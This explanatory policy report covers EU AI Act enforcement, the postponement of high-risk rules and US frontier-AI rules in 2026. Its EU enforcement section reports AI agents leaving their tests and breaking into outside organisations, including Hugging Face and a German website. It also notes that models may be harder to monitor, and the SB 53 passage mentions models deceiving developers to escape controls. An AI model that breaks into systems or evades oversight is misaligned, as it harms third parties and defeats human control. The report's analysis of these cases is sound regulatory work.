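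This reply is convincing for the many firms that use AI models or build on them. It is less convincing for a company like Mistral, which competes with much larger developers and has to meet similar requirements with fewer people. It will also become less convincing as training costs fall, since more European firms will be able to afford to train a model above the threshold. Raising the threshold would help answer this objection and reduce the AI Office's workload, provided the Commission remained willing to designate dangerous models below it.

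## The first AI Act inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's first major inquiries concern two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2026, both disclosed that their AI agents had gained access to outside organisations without permission during tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three other organisations. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the case tests whether a regional law can deal with harm that begins outside the region.

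### From informal talks to formal questions

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* cites an official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the hacks became public. But Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

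Reports differ on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, mainly because it sent them in several rounds. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than thirty companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received one. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about their duties under Article 55.

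This first round was a general check on the industry. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), most of the requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, and the Commission did not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any.

In early September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported another incident, in which its agents had taken over a European website and used it as a message board. "We have seen many losses of control recently," Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). He would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about this one for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. They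 may have told the Commission before they told the public.

On 11 September Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but did not say it was planning a recall. KIberblick noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

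By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 9 October it also held a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts to discuss models escaping their developers' control (European Commission). The experts warned that leading companies were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security, and that many incidents might go unreported.

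Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in Dublin on 14 October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient.

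In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, but their answers are not public. In early December the Commission said it was "currently assessing" them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. So far the Commission has only asked questions and has not found that either company broke the law.

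### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Lawyers had seen this dispute coming. In April 2025 Bertuzzi (2025), in *Applicability of EU’s AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions*, listed the Act's application during development among its unresolved issues. These are the main provisions, including two recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law but create no duties of their own:

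| Provision | Content | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) and recital 25 | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service | The companies |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | The companies |
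| Article 55(1)(b) | Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development | The Commission |
| Recital 97 | A provider's duties do not apply to its own model if it uses the model purely internally, the use is not essential to a product or service for others, and it does not affect people's rights | Depends on the use |

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. The Act's definitions support him. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that putting a system into service means using it for the first time for its intended purpose, and placing it on the market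 means making it available in the EU. A company that loses control of an agent has not intended the result or offered the agent to a customer.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this limit probably does not help the Commission. The term refers to planned, temporary tests outside the laboratory with human participants and official approval, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

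An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for regulating such incidents, but it doesn't settle what the law covers, because the exemption depends on whether a company has released the model, not on where the harm occurs.

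Article 55 is probably a better basis for the Commission's case. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that reading, the company may have breached the article through how it managed risk before the escape. Defence lawyers would reply that Article 55 covers only general-purpose models, and that the Act's definition of these excludes models still in development.

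The case may therefore depend on which models were involved. The Next Web named Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, as one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. Developers were already comparing Sol with rival models on a public leaderboard that month. If OpenAI was also offering Sol in the EU, it would find the exemption for unreleased models much harder to invoke, though it could argue that the version under test differed from the one on sale. The Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU.

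A company might also use an unreleased model internally for months to write code or carry out research, which goes beyond testing. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that Article 2(1) covers systems deployed only inside a company, and that the Act could cover a foreign developer whose staff in the EU use the output of an internal system. Article 2(8) arguably supports this view, since it exempts only what happens before a system goes into service, and regular use by employees may count as service. However, the argument is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them, which are the subject of Article 55.

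OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole Code of Practice. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to run lighter evaluations at stages they set in advance. But the full risk assessment and Model Report are due only when a company places the model on the market, so a company could use a powerful model internally for a long time without completing either.

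The Code creates no duties of its own, so it cannot extend the Act's scope. If the exemption covers the incidents, a company may have neglected its commitments under the Code without breaking the law. Still, a signatory would find it awkward to argue that it had no reason to consider risks during development.

Under the narrow reading, the EU could do little about a dangerous model until its developer released it, even if the model had already harmed Europeans. Under the broad one, a company could face European duties over an experiment it never meant to sell. That would be in tension with recital 25, which calls for respect for "freedom of science" in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act. If the Commission imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide which reading is correct.

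### What the AI Office could do next

The AI Office can keep asking questions. It can also seek a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, so the companies have a reason to answer carefully even while the Act's scope is in dispute.

The AI Office could also evaluate the models itself under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported the rule against logging such evaluations because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt its model to them. An evaluation could show whether a current model still tries to leave its test environment, but the AI Office needs the companies' records to establish what happened in the summer.

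The Commission and the companies could also negotiate. OpenAI or Anthropic could offer, for example, to isolate its test environments better and report escapes within a fixed time, and the Commission could make those promises binding. This would probably improve safety sooner than a long court case, but it would leave the law on testing unsettled, and the next company could raise the same objection.

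If the Commission opens formal proceedings and finds a breach, it can impose a fine. A recall seems much less likely, because withdrawing a product from European customers would not repair a company's testing facilities. A recall might make sense if the product behaved the same way outside tests.

### Too slow, too small and too trusting?

Before the AI Act's new enforcement powers took effect, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, described Europe's response to the Hugging Face break-in as "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months of enforcement, of which four have now passed, to set the tone for years.

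The pace is defensible, because the AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, and a poorly documented case on an untested legal question could easily fail in court. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". That threat gives the Commission a political reason to be careful, but there is no public evidence that it has slowed these inquiries.

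Staffing is a more serious weakness. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the staff working on advanced models range from 36 to about 40, the figure in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources did not match its tasks.

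The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 that the experts behind the Code's safety chapter recommended.

In an open letter to EU leaders, the civil society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the means to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use all its powers if necessary. The November questions illustrate the difficulty, because the Commission has to ask the companies themselves how many incidents they have had.

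The same was true of access to models. In spring 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, but Anthropic was less forthcoming about Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported Regnier's promise that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new powers may have helped, but Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos before they took effect.

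Regnier responds to doubts about enforcement by saying that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Officials also stress dialogue with companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists other sources of help: the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, a complaint tool and a secure channel for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel, which the Code's experts had proposed, partly answers the complaint about companies' own declarations, but only if someone is willing to come forward.

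### Cooperation with authorities outside the EU

American authorities have opened their own inquiries into both companies, but the Commission has not announced a joint investigation or an exchange of evidence with the Americans. If OpenAI gave each side a different account of the same incident, neither would necessarily notice.

Virkkunen has said that such incidents are often international and likely to recur, and that the EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. In July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she said the Commission had involved its "international partners" in its response to AI-enabled cyber threats. These discussions concern policy, and a shared policy would not by itself let investigators compare logs. The three groups behind the open letter also want the EU to support the international AI body that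 Canada has proposed.

For now, the AI Office has to get most of its evidence from the companies. The AI Act does not allow it to search an office in San Francisco, but it can send a request there without American permission. A developer with no European business could ignore such a request, even if its agents had broken into a European company, and the Commission would then need help from the developer's government.

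## Technical standards and the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Office is already questioning developers of general-purpose models, but most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Companies that sell software for sorting job applications, for example, were supposed to follow them from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and postponed the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as the law is formally titled, gives late technical standards as one of the main reasons.

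### How a voluntary standard gains legal effect

A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, and companies are normally free to ignore it. The AI Act relies on standards because its own requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 14, for instance, requires that people can oversee a system effectively, but it does not specify how a developer of hiring software should test whether recruiters notice the software's mistakes.

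CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are writing the European standards on AI. The Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, the associations write it, and the Commission reviews the result and, if the review is positive, publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

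Publication creates a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a company following the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that it is good enough. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products without an outside body. If such a product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may assess it without an outside body only if it has followed harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, for all of the Act's requirements.

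EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI standard to complete the procedure. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management and incident reporting, and to specify which staff are responsible. According to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, the draft turned these duties into controls that companies can implement and audit. The dates below for the vote and the final step come from CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

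| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Draft for public comment | CEN and CENELEC | 30 October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Announcement of publication | CEN and CENELEC | 30 July 2026 |
| Reference in the Official Journal | European Commission | 14 October 2026 |

The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is an overstatement. EN 18286 covers quality management, which governs how a company works, so a company could follow it closely and still sell a hiring tool that is less accurate for older applicants. For the tool itself to be presumed accurate enough, the company would need to follow another standard, which does not exist yet.

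There is also some doubt about whether the presumption covers Article 17. In its standards request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. EN 18286 was intended to provide the presumption for Article 17 too, and the amending law refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that contains that article. Authorities will probably accept that Article 17 is covered, but no court has ruled on the question.

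### International standards and European departures

ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, also write AI standards together. CEN and CENELEC can adopt these standards unchanged, develop standards jointly with ISO and IEC, or write their own. They are drafting a standard with ISO and IEC on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. They wrote their own quality management standard, which Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

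ISO and IEC had already published a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its development and use of AI. The organisation must consider how its AI affects people, but it sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The AI Act leaves companies less freedom, because it protects the health, safety and rights of people outside the company, such as rejected job applicants. As Smith points out, "quality" in EN 18286 therefore means compliance.

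A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 can build on its existing management system by using a mapping between that system and the Act's obligations, according to *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a page from the British standards body BSI. But only EN 18286 has a reference in the Official Journal, so following ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the Act. BSI sells EN 18286 as a British standard, although the AI Act is not British law, partly to help firms that want access to EU markets.

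A single worldwide standard would be cheaper for companies that sell in many countries, but it would make the EU depend on committees whose American and Chinese members have no duty to write standards that fit European law.

### Missed deadlines and closed meetings

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline of April 2025 and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the rest were still in development. The first usable standard took 41 months from the Commission's request.

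General-purpose models have only the Code of Practice, because the Commission has still not requested any standards for them. If it requested them now and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would arrive in 2030. Experts wrote the Code in about a year. Because the technology changes quickly, the Code may well be the better choice, even though it has less legal force than a standard.

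Critics also object to how the standards bodies work. The trade union confederation ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry that September (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, 2025). The group argued that CEN and CENELEC are not required to publish drafters' names or the minutes of meetings, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of participants (CADE, *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*).

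On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman found no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. Two days later, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Ombudsman nevertheless called for more openness about how the standards are developed. Some outside groups do take part, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the start.

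The complaint matters because drafters' technical choices can affect what the law allows. For example, drafters who decide how to measure bias in hiring software influence how much unequal treatment the law will tolerate in practice. But wider participation could further delay work that is already late.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, expected to agree in late April 2026 but were still arguing about the list of regulated products. A briefing by Parliament's researchers says the two institutions adopted the law on 29 May, but the Official Journal records that Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved it on 29 June. The law is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

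| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National test environments for new AI systems ("regulatory sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
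| Ban on systems that create non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus left the Act's eight earlier bans and its rules for general-purpose models in force. It also kept most of the requirements that high-risk systems will eventually have to meet.

The new ban covers tools designed to "undress" people in photographs. It also prohibits companies from selling a general image generator in the EU if the generator foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. An organisation that merely uses the generator breaks the rule only if it does so to create the prohibited material.

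The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When supervising them, the Office may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

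Other changes reduced the burden on companies. Firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized can now submit simpler documentation, as smaller ones already could. Companies now need only take measures to help their staff learn about AI, rather than ensure that they know enough. The changes also moved machinery almost entirely out of the Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. By August 2027 it must also identify which of the Act's duties are unnecessary because other product laws already give enough protection.

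### Why the EU postponed the rules

The official explanation for the postponement is that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities meant to enforce the rules. The record supports this. CEN and CENELEC had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed the postponement. The Commission had also wanted the rules to start earlier if the standards were ready, and no later than the dates that became law.

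Missing standards made compliance more expensive and uncertain, but rarely impossible. The rules for general-purpose models took effect without any harmonised standards. When the standards bodies fell behind, the Commission could have written common specifications, which carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. These specifications were also late, according to the Official Journal. The EU therefore postponed its rules partly because its own institutions and member states had not finished their own work.

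Concerns about competitiveness better explain other parts of the package, such as the simpler paperwork for mid-sized firms, which late standards cannot account for. ETUC's newsletter describes the Commission's proposal as part of a wider effort to reduce burdens on European businesses. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that official language about "simplification" and protecting competitiveness echoed Mario Draghi's report on the European economy.

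The European companies that asked for a two-year pause in July 2025 got a delay of sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve months for regulated products. Their request came four months before the Commission's proposal and may have influenced it, but the timing is weak evidence because the standards were also falling behind schedule in those months.

The evidence that the American government caused the delay is weaker still. It consists mainly of Vice-President Vance's warning in Paris and American objections to the Code of Practice. But the Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models and gave the AI Office more power over the chatbots built on them. If American complaints had been decisive, the largest American developers would probably have received more relief. Pressure from the American government may still have made a delay more attractive to European politicians.

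### Criticism from both sides

Because of the delay, a job applicant rejected by software in 2027 will have fewer safeguards than the original law promised. General data protection and discrimination law still apply, but they do not require the developer to meet the AI Act's standards for testing, data quality and human oversight before selling the software.

The delay will also have effects after December 2027. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in October 2027, for example, can keep selling the same tool to private employers for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet them at launch. How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change, since developers update most software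 often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

Raposo, by contrast, criticises the Omnibus for changing too little, arguing that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time. This is largely right about the core requirements, which companies will face in much the same form in 2027. But it underrates the changes for machinery makers and smaller firms, and the Commission's new power to remove duplicate duties could matter a good deal.

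The two criticisms are compatible. If the requirements are sound, the postponement makes people wait longer for protection they should already have, and if they are excessive, it only delays when companies must meet them.

The postponement may not leave enough time to finish the standards. EN 18286 took just under a year to go from public comment to publication in the Official Journal, and the rules for hiring and credit scoring take effect in just under a year. At that pace, a draft not yet open for comment will miss the date, and companies would also need time to adopt the finished standard. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready, unless the EU amends the Act again.

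## The United States: voluntary federal arrangements and binding state laws

Most leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Federal policy on frontier models consists of presidential orders, voluntary agreements and occasional emergency measures. The binding rules written specifically for these models come from the states, mainly California and New York, and the Trump administration has tried to override them.

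### From Biden's order to Executive Order 14409

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from AI safety to security concerns such as cyberattacks.

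In its first year the new administration focused on removing rules. It became stricter in 2026, when the cyber risks of new models became obvious, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The original proposal gave the government 90 days to examine a model before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The final text also gained a clause ruling out a mandatory scheme, according to Just Security.

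Under this order, number 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

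A company can therefore legally ignore the whole procedure. If it takes part, it may wait longer than 30 days to sell its model, because public release usually comes after the trusted partners have had access. The order sets no deadline for the government's answers, and a company has little chance of contesting a designation based on classified evidence, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) points out. The test covers only cyber capabilities, whereas governments at Bletchley and Seoul also worried about biological weapons and loss of human control.

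### A framework the public cannot read

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August 2026 but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. On 4 August, more than ten companies sent representatives to the White House to go through it. According to Gao, officials told them that the reviews would not apply to open-weight models for now. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could hinder the British institute and the EU's AI Office, which both need access to American models.

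The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to do well on them, or attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. That reason doesn't justify hiding the procedure, the time limits or the categories of model. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from left and right has asked for publication, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A start-up that has never seen the rules will find it harder to plan a release than a company that attended the preview.

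The exemption for open-weight models leaves a large gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist, Joseph Hoefer, who said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A voluntary arrangement with American companies can't cover Chinese laboratories. The EU's rules apply to those laboratories, at least on paper, if they offer their models in Europe.

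### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the network of safety institutes, has separate agreements with AI companies to test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the access that companies give under the June order will contribute to CAISI's work or remain separate from it. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge and gives CAISI's parent body only a consultative role.

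No law requires companies to sign such an agreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not require the results to be public and did not include every frontier developer.

In practice, companies have reasons to cooperate because the federal government is an important customer. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. The memorandum concerns the use of models, not testing, but a company that wants federal contracts might hesitate to refuse a request for access.

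### The hold on Claude Fable 5

Less than two weeks after Trump signed the June order, the government showed that it did not have to rely on cooperation. According to Gao, a directive from the Commerce Department's export control bureau forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Fable 5, offline. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models entirely because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

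Unlike the order, the directive was binding. Export control law lets the government restrict technology for national security reasons, and companies that disobey risk heavy penalties. Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved individually. OpenAI had no formal duty to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

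Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar argument. "Licensing" seems too strong a word for the framework itself, since a licence normally comes with published conditions and a right of appeal. Under the framework, a company can release its model without permission, though the government may object.

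These measures control who may use a model, so they do little about accidents inside a company. OpenAI was still operating Sol, a model in the GPT-5.6 series, when Sol and one other model broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. The hold on Anthropic's models was also temporary, and by December the company had released a later version, Fable 5.2, to the public.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

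- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

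All six companies had already made the Seoul pledges, which committed them only to explaining how outsiders take part in checking compliance, "if at all". The promise of an outside auditor goes further, but the companies choose their own auditors, and none of the four layers includes a threshold at which a company must stop.

The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with the AI Act, under which the same companies risk fines of up to 3% of global turnover. A company can follow both, but only the EU can penalize it for noncompliance.

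The promises could still have some legal effect in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices and has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. It might treat a false claim about an independent audit the same way, although this is untested.

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that companies were "accepting responsibility". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

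### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and after amendments that brought it close to the Californian law, it applies from January 2027. Both laws place most of their duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The compute threshold is the same as in Biden's repealed order and ten times the EU's. A model with 400 billion parameters, all used for each token, and 15 trillion training tokens is well above the EU's threshold, but neither state law covers it. A model trained on the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold.

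| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
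| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report to a new state office | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

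The state laws mainly require disclosure. A company must publish how it assesses catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither state can order a company to withdraw a model for having inadequate safeguards. New York's legislature first passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law omits it.

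California's fines are also small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is about 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

SB 53 is stronger than the AI Act in two respects. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, with limited redactions, whereas signatories to the EU's Code can send theirs to the AI Office and publish only a summary. SB 53 also clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, so they have less room to dispute whether the law covers unreleased models, a dispute that complicates the EU's inquiries.

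However, SB 53 has a fairly narrow definition of the incidents that companies must report. Most categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts, but only if this increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A company may therefore not have to report a break-in at another company if nobody is injured.

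### Lawsuits and investigations

General laws on negligence, fraud and consumer protection apply to AI companies whether or not a legislature has written rules for AI. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on subjects including safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which the state considers a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

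A court could award damages far larger than SB 53's fines, and the evidence might become public. But lawsuits start only after the harm has occurred, and they take years.

### The attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and a federal agency can override one only with powers Congress has given it. The administration has therefore tried to persuade Congress to act and to pressure the states.

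In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and the administration considered using federal funds to pressure states to drop them. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* summarises a proposal that Congress override state AI laws without creating new regulators.

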